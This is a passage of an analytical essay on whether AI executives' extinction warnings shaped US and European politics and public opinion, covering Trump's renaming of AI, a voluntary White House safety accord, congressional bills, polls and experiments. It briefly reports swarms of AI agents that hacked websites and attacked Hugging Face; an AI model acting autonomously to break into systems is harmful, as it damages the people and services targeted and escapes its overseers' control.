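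Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and in the same passage offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train AI. The Commission had proposed its AI Act more than two years earlier, so the statement cannot have prompted Europe's plans to regulate AI, though it could support them.

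### Vance in Paris

The next American administration took up the critics' argument instead. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". When a huge incumbent company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen and Ng had made this capture argument in 2023. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

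In May 2025 Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read one of the warnings, *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo's group. Two months later the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove regulations that slowed AI down.

### Trump keeps the word and rejects the warning

*What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), published on 14 September, said Trump had "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering". The same day, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and compared it to his impeachments, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

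Trump meant the question to raise suspicion, but it comes close to an argument that the leaders are sincere, since companies seldom ask for rules that would ruin them. It is also hard to reconcile with his adviser David Sacks's view that Anthropic wants regulation for its own advantage, because the same rules can hardly both bankrupt the company and entrench it.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide that Monday after industry leaders called for slower development. The fall is some evidence against the theory that such calls are meant to raise valuations. It is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because investors were reacting to the prospect of slower growth.

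Eight days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". He thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the new name and asked Congress to write it into law.

Superintelligence normally means AI far more capable than the best humans, but under the order "super intelligence" covers everything that agencies used to call AI. That includes America.gov, a chatbot that Trump unveiled the same day to help people find government services. Trump has kept the term's suggestion of enormous power but dropped its association with danger and the requirement that the AI far surpass humans.

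Zuckerberg and Musk also used "superintelligence" in place of "AI" on their companies' earnings calls that autumn, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Trump's order may have encouraged them, but Zuckerberg was already promising everyone a personal superintelligence in 2025. Neither man needed to frighten shareholders to use the word.

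### The White House accord

On the day of the order, Trump had more than two dozen technology leaders to lunch. He then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Pichai. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems in ways nobody intended.
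2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to oversee it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. NPR also notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

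Two weeks earlier, Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, which Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed. All three could sign the accord because none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

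The president advertised the industry's product as super intelligence and left the companies to police themselves, which resembles what Gebru accused the industry of seeking. But the warnings did not persuade him to do this. He dismissed them, and he gave the same terms to Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had played down the danger, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). At most, the warnings added to the political pressure he wanted to relieve.

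That pressure had other sources. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, mentions the rogue agents, but also local anger about data centres, which threatened Republicans in the November elections. At the lunch, the companies promised to do more for the towns where they build. Trump said afterwards that data centres were "going to be very popular".

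Trump was more cautious in dealing with China than in his post about the hoax. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, NPR reports. Trump then played down the agreement, asking why he would want to do anything while America was leading.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

The day after Trump renamed AI at the UN, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to make superintelligence illegal. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

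The bill defines superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is loose, because AI already outperforms nearly everyone at many mental tasks. The second describes the danger directly, but a regulator could not safely test whether a system meets it. If Congress also enacted Trump's terminology, it would have to explain why one law banned superintelligence while the government used what it called "super intelligence" to answer questions about passports.

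Sanders had been working on AI for months. In June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds into a public fund. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that he would hold a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the planned speakers as Hinton, the campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Sanders also found an ally in Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men think unchecked AI is dangerous and Washington is too slow.

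Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, asking Congress to outlaw something their employers were spending billions of dollars to build. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

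The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but company leaders risk this kind of response when they talk about extinction.

### The bipartisan bill and Coxon's part in it

A less drastic bill had better prospects. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, negotiated it with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Rozen, the draft would have let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing how the government could block the release of an unsafe model and how a company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

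The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing the three senators together, and attributes this effect to Hubinger's confirming within hours what Coxon had said. The dates make this doubtful. Coxon posted on the evening of 8 September. Early on the 10th, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The senators are unlikely to have both agreed to negotiate on such a subject and nearly finished a bill in a day and a half. Coxon probably helped an existing bill by making it urgent and newsworthy.

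Cruz also had a reason to negotiate that was unrelated to extinction. He had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the idea. The new bill offered him part of what he had sought. If he had supported the final version, his vote would not have shown whether he feared superintelligence or opposed California's AI laws.

The talks soon slowed. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far to go. Trump said on the 14th that existing powers were enough, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, planned no action before the elections. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he later called the fears a Chinese psychological operation. On 29 September, hours before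 the White House lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* as saying that the senators did not yet have a bipartisan agreement. He said a committee could vote only after the elections, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

Other bills were older still. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal programme to assess advanced AI, and they now asked Senate leaders for a vote on it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Solender writes that the "doomsday warnings" had revived such proposals. The effect claim holds for Congress in the sense that the warnings helped legislators who already wanted to act win attention for their proposals.

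None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Moran and two Democrats are starting a House caucus on AI safety, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946. Sanders has declared AI a national emergency. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

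### Calls for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). In June 2023 he had already called the alarm bells over AI deafening and said they were "loudest from the developers who designed it".

Two weeks before Guterres's appeal, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the Paris Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United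 States and China did not. The companies whose leaders warn most were again more willing to sign than Meta, though this commitment too required little of them.

### Whom politicians cite

The table compares the people and events that politicians used to support their positions.

| Politician | Whom or what they cited | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak and von der Leyen, 2023 | Company leaders and scientists, through the extinction statement | Government testing (Sunak); an expert panel (von der Leyen) |
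| Guterres, 2023 | AI's developers | International oversight |
| Vance, 2025 | Large companies' requests for rules, as a reason for distrust | Fewer rules |
| Trump, 2026 | China's refusal to hold AI back; Google's trouble with building permits | Self-regulation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2026 | Swarms of AI agents that had hacked websites | Compulsory federal assessment |
| Sanders, 2026 | Independent scientists, a campaigner and an investigator, whom he invited to brief senators; lab employees | A ban |
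| Slotkin, 2026 | The history of nuclear power | A joint committee and limits on AI |

In 2023 politicians who accepted the warning relied heavily on company leaders for both the claim and its authority. By 2026 those who wanted strict laws could point to actual incidents. Blumenthal, who had once taken a warning about humanity's existence to be about jobs, now wrote with Hawley that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. Seven rows are too few to prove a general change, but they show what we would expect if incidents persuade legislators more than a chief executive's opinion does.

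A citation is weak evidence of what changed a politician's mind, because politicians cite whoever will convince their audience. A senator worried about his voters' electricity bills may quote a Nobel laureate because it sounds more dignified. Trump's post mentions Xi and Google, but AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Huang and Sacks advise him. These advisers from the technology business told him not to worry.

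The order of events can rule out some causes. Coxon cannot have inspired a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a year before he resigned. But by mid-September 2026, legislators had heard about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's appeal, and they faced an election in which many voters were angry about data centres. All of these pushed towards regulation within about two months, so it is much harder to tell which of them mattered. Leike's widely read complaint about OpenAI in 2024 came without comparable incidents and produced no such rush of proposals. This suggests that a warning from an insider has more effect when something has already gone wrong, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the election.

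### Dinners, fellowships and campaigns

Company leaders can meet heads of government in private, which most citizens never get to do. Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September, according to ABC News. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had attended a state dinner three days earlier. On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. If Amodei asked for binding rules at the dinner, he did not get them. Sunak's meeting in 2023 is a better example of influence, because his government recorded that the visitors had discussed existential threats, and it changed its policy within weeks. Other people were also urging him to act, so the meeting may have been only one of several causes.

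In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to require licences that would protect the leading labs.

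Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies and that its fellows hold a range of views. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies with no particular interest in extinction risk were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association.

Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any legislator voted differently because of them. The offices choose their fellows, so a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to pick one who shares that worry. A stronger test would compare how each office's actions changed after its fellow arrived with how they changed at similar offices without a fellow. Congress's record gives little sign of a takeover, since Congress still had not passed a law on catastrophic risk three years after the report.

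Campaign groups work more openly. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies. It cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts. Many of these groups work mainly on consumer rights or corporate power, and they added catastrophic risk to their existing demands.

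The British group ControlAI offers one of the clearest examples of how politicians took up the subject. It approaches members of Parliament and the House of Lords one at a time, explains the risk of extinction and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. By its own count it had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 had signed its statement. ControlAI opens the statement by noting that scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It uses the executives' words to demand restrictions that go well beyond what most of them want. ControlAI is not wholly separate from the industry, since one of its backers is Tallinn, the early investor in Anthropic, but its demands would significantly hurt that company's business.

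ControlAI knows whom it met and who signed afterwards, so its influence is easier to trace than that of conversations at a state dinner. But its figures overstate that influence if the members who agree to meet were already worried. The group could test this by approaching a randomly chosen half of the members first, then comparing how many in each half had signed before it contacted the rest.

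## Surveys of experts, officials and the public

Politicians who fear superintelligence may only be repeating what AI companies told them. If company publicity were the main source of that fear, AI researchers outside the companies should worry much less than people inside them.

### Researchers outside the companies

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed scientists who publish at the main AI conferences several times since 2016. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports on the group's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or bring about a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, uses the survey to argue against the theory that the warnings are a corporate plot, but he did not collect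 the data.

The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. In one version of the question, 1,321 people gave the probability they put on future AI advances causing the same outcome. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

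The apparent doubling of the median from 2023 to 2024 may come from comparing different questions. If more than half of the 2024 respondents said 10 percent or more, their median was at least 10 percent. But the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and one of them already had a median of 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the version.

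The oldest survey, from 2016, is the most useful for judging the companies' influence. OpenAI was then less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist, but the median researcher already gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 5 percent again in 2022, and on most versions of the question in 2023, after months of headlines about extinction. The researchers' worry therefore predates the companies' publicity, which seems to have changed it little. These results do not show that any chief executive is sincere, but they do show that many researchers shared the worry about AI that executives express.

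### Who answered, and what they were asked

Some scientists distrust these numbers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and only about 14 percent took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined after reading the questions because he thought many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has publicly argued for slowing AI down, which gives sceptics another reason to check the wording.

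On the version of the question where 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone invited could range from roughly 7 percent, if none of the researchers who did not respond would have given that answer, to roughly 93 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but people who worry about extinction may well be more willing to answer questions about it, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

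Survey results can be skewed when people respond because the topic interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk, when asked a question adapted from the 2023 survey beforehand, gave a median answer of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The same caution applies to a survey that Sandle (2026) described in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result is striking if they resemble the field as a whole, but much less so if they volunteered because they were alarmed.

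Researchers also give different answers when nobody mentions extinction first. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, cites a University College London survey that asked researchers open questions about what worried them. They mostly wrote about misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance. The post's title overstates the finding, since a researcher can put extinction at 5 percent and still name misinformation as the bigger worry. But a survey that asks only for the probability of extinction can't show how high extinction ranks among researchers' concerns, and critics who complain of distraction care mostly about that ranking.

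### Forecasters and officials

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks AI experts and superforecasters the same questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

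People who expect a disaster of that size do not necessarily expect extinction, which would be far worse. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Most superforecasters do not work for AI companies, and they have been skeptical about extinction, so their agreement with the experts on smaller disasters is good evidence that people can expect serious harm from AI without having been misled by the labs. Their doubts about extinction carry less weight than they did in 2022, because superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI's progress.

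Surveys of people in government are rarer, and the most useful one covers local officials rather than members of Congress. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Sophia Hatz and colleagues compared answers from 2022 with answers from 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The officials expected AI to bring some benefits but also more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most supported government oversight in both years. Support for regulation rose most among Republicans, from a minority to a majority.

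The change among Republicans came in the year of the extinction statement, but millions of people also first used a chatbot that year. The officials' main worries were close to those of Bender and Gebru, so talk of extinction had apparently not distracted the officials from present harms. Members of Congress may think differently, since they hear from company leaders in person.

### Why people say they changed their minds

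People who explain in public why they became more worried, or came to expect superintelligence sooner, usually cite what AI systems had achieved. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with many followers in the industry, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, which is a separate question from whether it would take control.

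Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar reason in 2023, telling the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had doubted for decades that such methods could produce real thought, said that year that the new language models terrified him. None of these men got his views from a company, although companies built the systems that impressed them.

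Yoshua Bengio had heard the warnings long before he acted on them. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI but, by his own later judgement, did not take the danger seriously enough until he saw ChatGPT. He suspects he ignored the danger because he wanted to feel good about his work. On this account, the argument alone had little effect on him, but it helped him understand the evidence when he saw it.

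Others do cite the people giving the warnings. Bernie Sanders told Gizmodo in 2025 that very knowledgeable people, including one he had talked to that day, feared that humans would lose control of AI. Politicians cannot easily test models themselves, so they reasonably rely on experts, and warnings may matter more to them than to scientists. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and crediting the evidence sounds better than admitting that an executive frightened them. A researcher who had absorbed the fear from colleagues or the news might sincerely give the same explanation as Hinton.

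### One question over three years

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The figures come from YouGov's first poll on the question, YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
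| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

The spring 2026 poll covered 1,099 people and has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2), so the rise from 36 to 45 percent is probably real. The difference between 46 and 45 percent is too small to distinguish from sampling error, and Americans were about as worried after three years of warnings as they had been at the start.

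When YouGov took its first poll in early April 2023, nearly half of Americans were already concerned. This was days after the letter calling for a pause, but almost two months before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement. That statement therefore can't have caused the concern, though the letter, ChatGPT or decades of films about killer machines may have.

Concern fell while Altman was reassuring people and rose again later, as the effect claim would predict. But the shock of ChatGPT also wore off, and by 2026 people were angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs. Attitudes that have little to do with extinction followed the same path. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The timing also fits the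 effect claim poorly, because much of the later rise in YouGov's figures came between March and June 2025, when Altman still sounded calm.

A British poll better supports the claim that the warnings affected public opinion. In 2023, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by 10 points, and YouGov (2023) linked the jump to the extinction statement and the sensational headlines about it. But ChatGPT became famous over the same months, which could also explain the jump. Separating their effects would require a country where people used ChatGPT but nobody reported the statement, or an experiment that showed the warning to only some people.

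By September 2026, American liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the new figures at 61 and 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so the warnings alone do not explain why only liberals became more concerned. Liberals may have come to distrust technology billionaires who befriended Trump, while conservatives had a president and a vice-president who mocked the fear. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

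### How wording changes the answer

Headlines in September 2026 gave higher figures. On the 16th, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds. The two articles may describe the same poll, so they should not be counted as separate evidence. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cited a Politico poll and wrote that most Americans "are buying" what AI leaders tell them about the destruction of humanity. However, people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified, and those who agree with Altman may not have got the idea from him.

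At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure, 73 percent. In late spring, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) had found 27 percent. The questions in the three polls in the table seem to be about the same fear.

| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
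| YouGov, March to April | They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, May to June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The wording explains much of the difference. Almost anything "could potentially threaten" survival, so people can agree with that phrase even if they think the danger is small. They can also be very concerned about an unlikely event if it would be terrible enough. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, and fewer people said yes. Even "likely" has no fixed meaning to respondents. In 2023, for example, 44 percent of YouGov's respondents called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

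Differences in method also affect the results. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone a random sample, while YouGov's respondents volunteer for an online panel and can choose "not sure", as 18 percent did in spring 2026. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure from 45 to 54 percent and closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac. Some of the remaining gap may be a real increase after the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, but the polls asked different questions, so they cannot show how much.

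Changing a poll's wording does not always change its results. Critics complained that the first YouGov poll of April 2023 had made people fearful by mentioning "profound risks" beforehand. YouGov then changed the order of the questions and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, but the share concerned about it was again 46 percent. Naming AI as the cause may have raised concern slightly. Only 43 percent in the revised poll were concerned about human extinction in general, although that figure should be at least as high because it includes extinction by AI.

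Americans' general opinion of AI changed little over the summer of 2026, despite the most prominent warnings so far. In March, 55 percent told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, after the agents' attack, Coxon's posts and the calls for a slowdown, 53 percent said so. The biggest rise had come earlier, from 44 percent in April 2025. The question was about daily life, so people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

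### Fear that ranks low

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all the voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but a quarter thought so and did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who held that belief and made AI a priority. The figures also imply that about two-thirds of the voters who named AI had some other reason, such as jobs, though rounding makes that estimate rough.

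Voters would presumably rank extinction higher if it seemed as real to them as their electricity bills. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. The poll ended in early June, a few weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so it measured opinion before the events that frightened the industry.

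People also worry less about extinction than about more immediate dangers. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race. On a list of fifteen other harms, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 percent about privacy, 46 percent about the power of technology companies and 45 percent about jobs. The lowest figure on the list, 37 percent for the reinforcement of social biases, was still twice the figure for extinction. In September, Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own.

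These rankings are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction claim, though people might have worried even more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Most Americans would accept slower progress. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Amodei's call for a slower pace was therefore popular, but someone could support it solely out of fear for their job.

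### What insiders expect and the public does not

Anthropic compared its staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about what it would be able to do in the next few years. Anthropic chose the question, and its employees were willing to bet their careers on rapid progress.

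The public seems to expect little progress in AI. YouGov found in spring 2026 that 26 percent of Americans thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28 percent thought it would be in ten years. Many people who fear the end of the human race therefore probably do not share the insiders' reasoning that rapid progress leads to superintelligence, which then escapes control.

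A panel of outside experts and superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 was much more cautious than Anthropic's staff. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Outperforming these professionals is a much higher bar than making one Nobel-level discovery, but the difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2050.

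Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Many researchers evidently see both a good chance of large benefits and a real chance of catastrophe, as Amodei does in his essays. If the companies' message had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share some of the hope as well as the fear.

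### Whether people trust the speakers

No prominent poll seems to have asked Americans directly whether they think company leaders mean their warnings or use them as marketing. The closest questions are about trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025, and that trust among adults under 30 fell from 30 to 20 percent.

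Many people distrust the leaders but share their fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent distrusted the leaders, so at least 47 percent were in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). These people may think that the leaders are lying about their motives, or that they are honest about the danger and reckless enough to create it anyway. The first opinion resembles Seymour's and the second resembles Coxon's, but we can't tell from the poll how many people hold each.

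A British survey came closer to testing whether the public believes a particular executive. Nearly six in ten people in the UK agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects in general, so many probably agreed with Amodei because he had said what they already feared.

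## Experiments on how warnings change people's views

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show what a warning changes, because researchers choose at random who reads it. Most experiments on AI warnings have tested the distraction claim or looked for messages that would make people campaign. Hardly any have tested whether warnings help companies sell AI.

### The distraction argument, step by step

Critics usually state the distraction claim in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, used editorials and interviews to reconstruct it as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

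1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that talk that has these effects distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

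Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings about extinction bring AI companies money and influence, or that they distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives had influence over policy long before they talked about extinction. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

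They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another, since rules for current systems may also make later ones safer. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from their training data, a step that someone worried about superintelligence may think useless.

These replies weaken the argument without refuting it. ChatGPT can explain most of the investment even if talk of extinction added some. The formal version is also needlessly hard to defend, because it requires all four effects, and a critic could say that any one is enough. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer. But the distraction argument has been useful to industry too. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's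 president of global affairs, who said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

### What 10,800 people said after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract individuals from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with different participants each time: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

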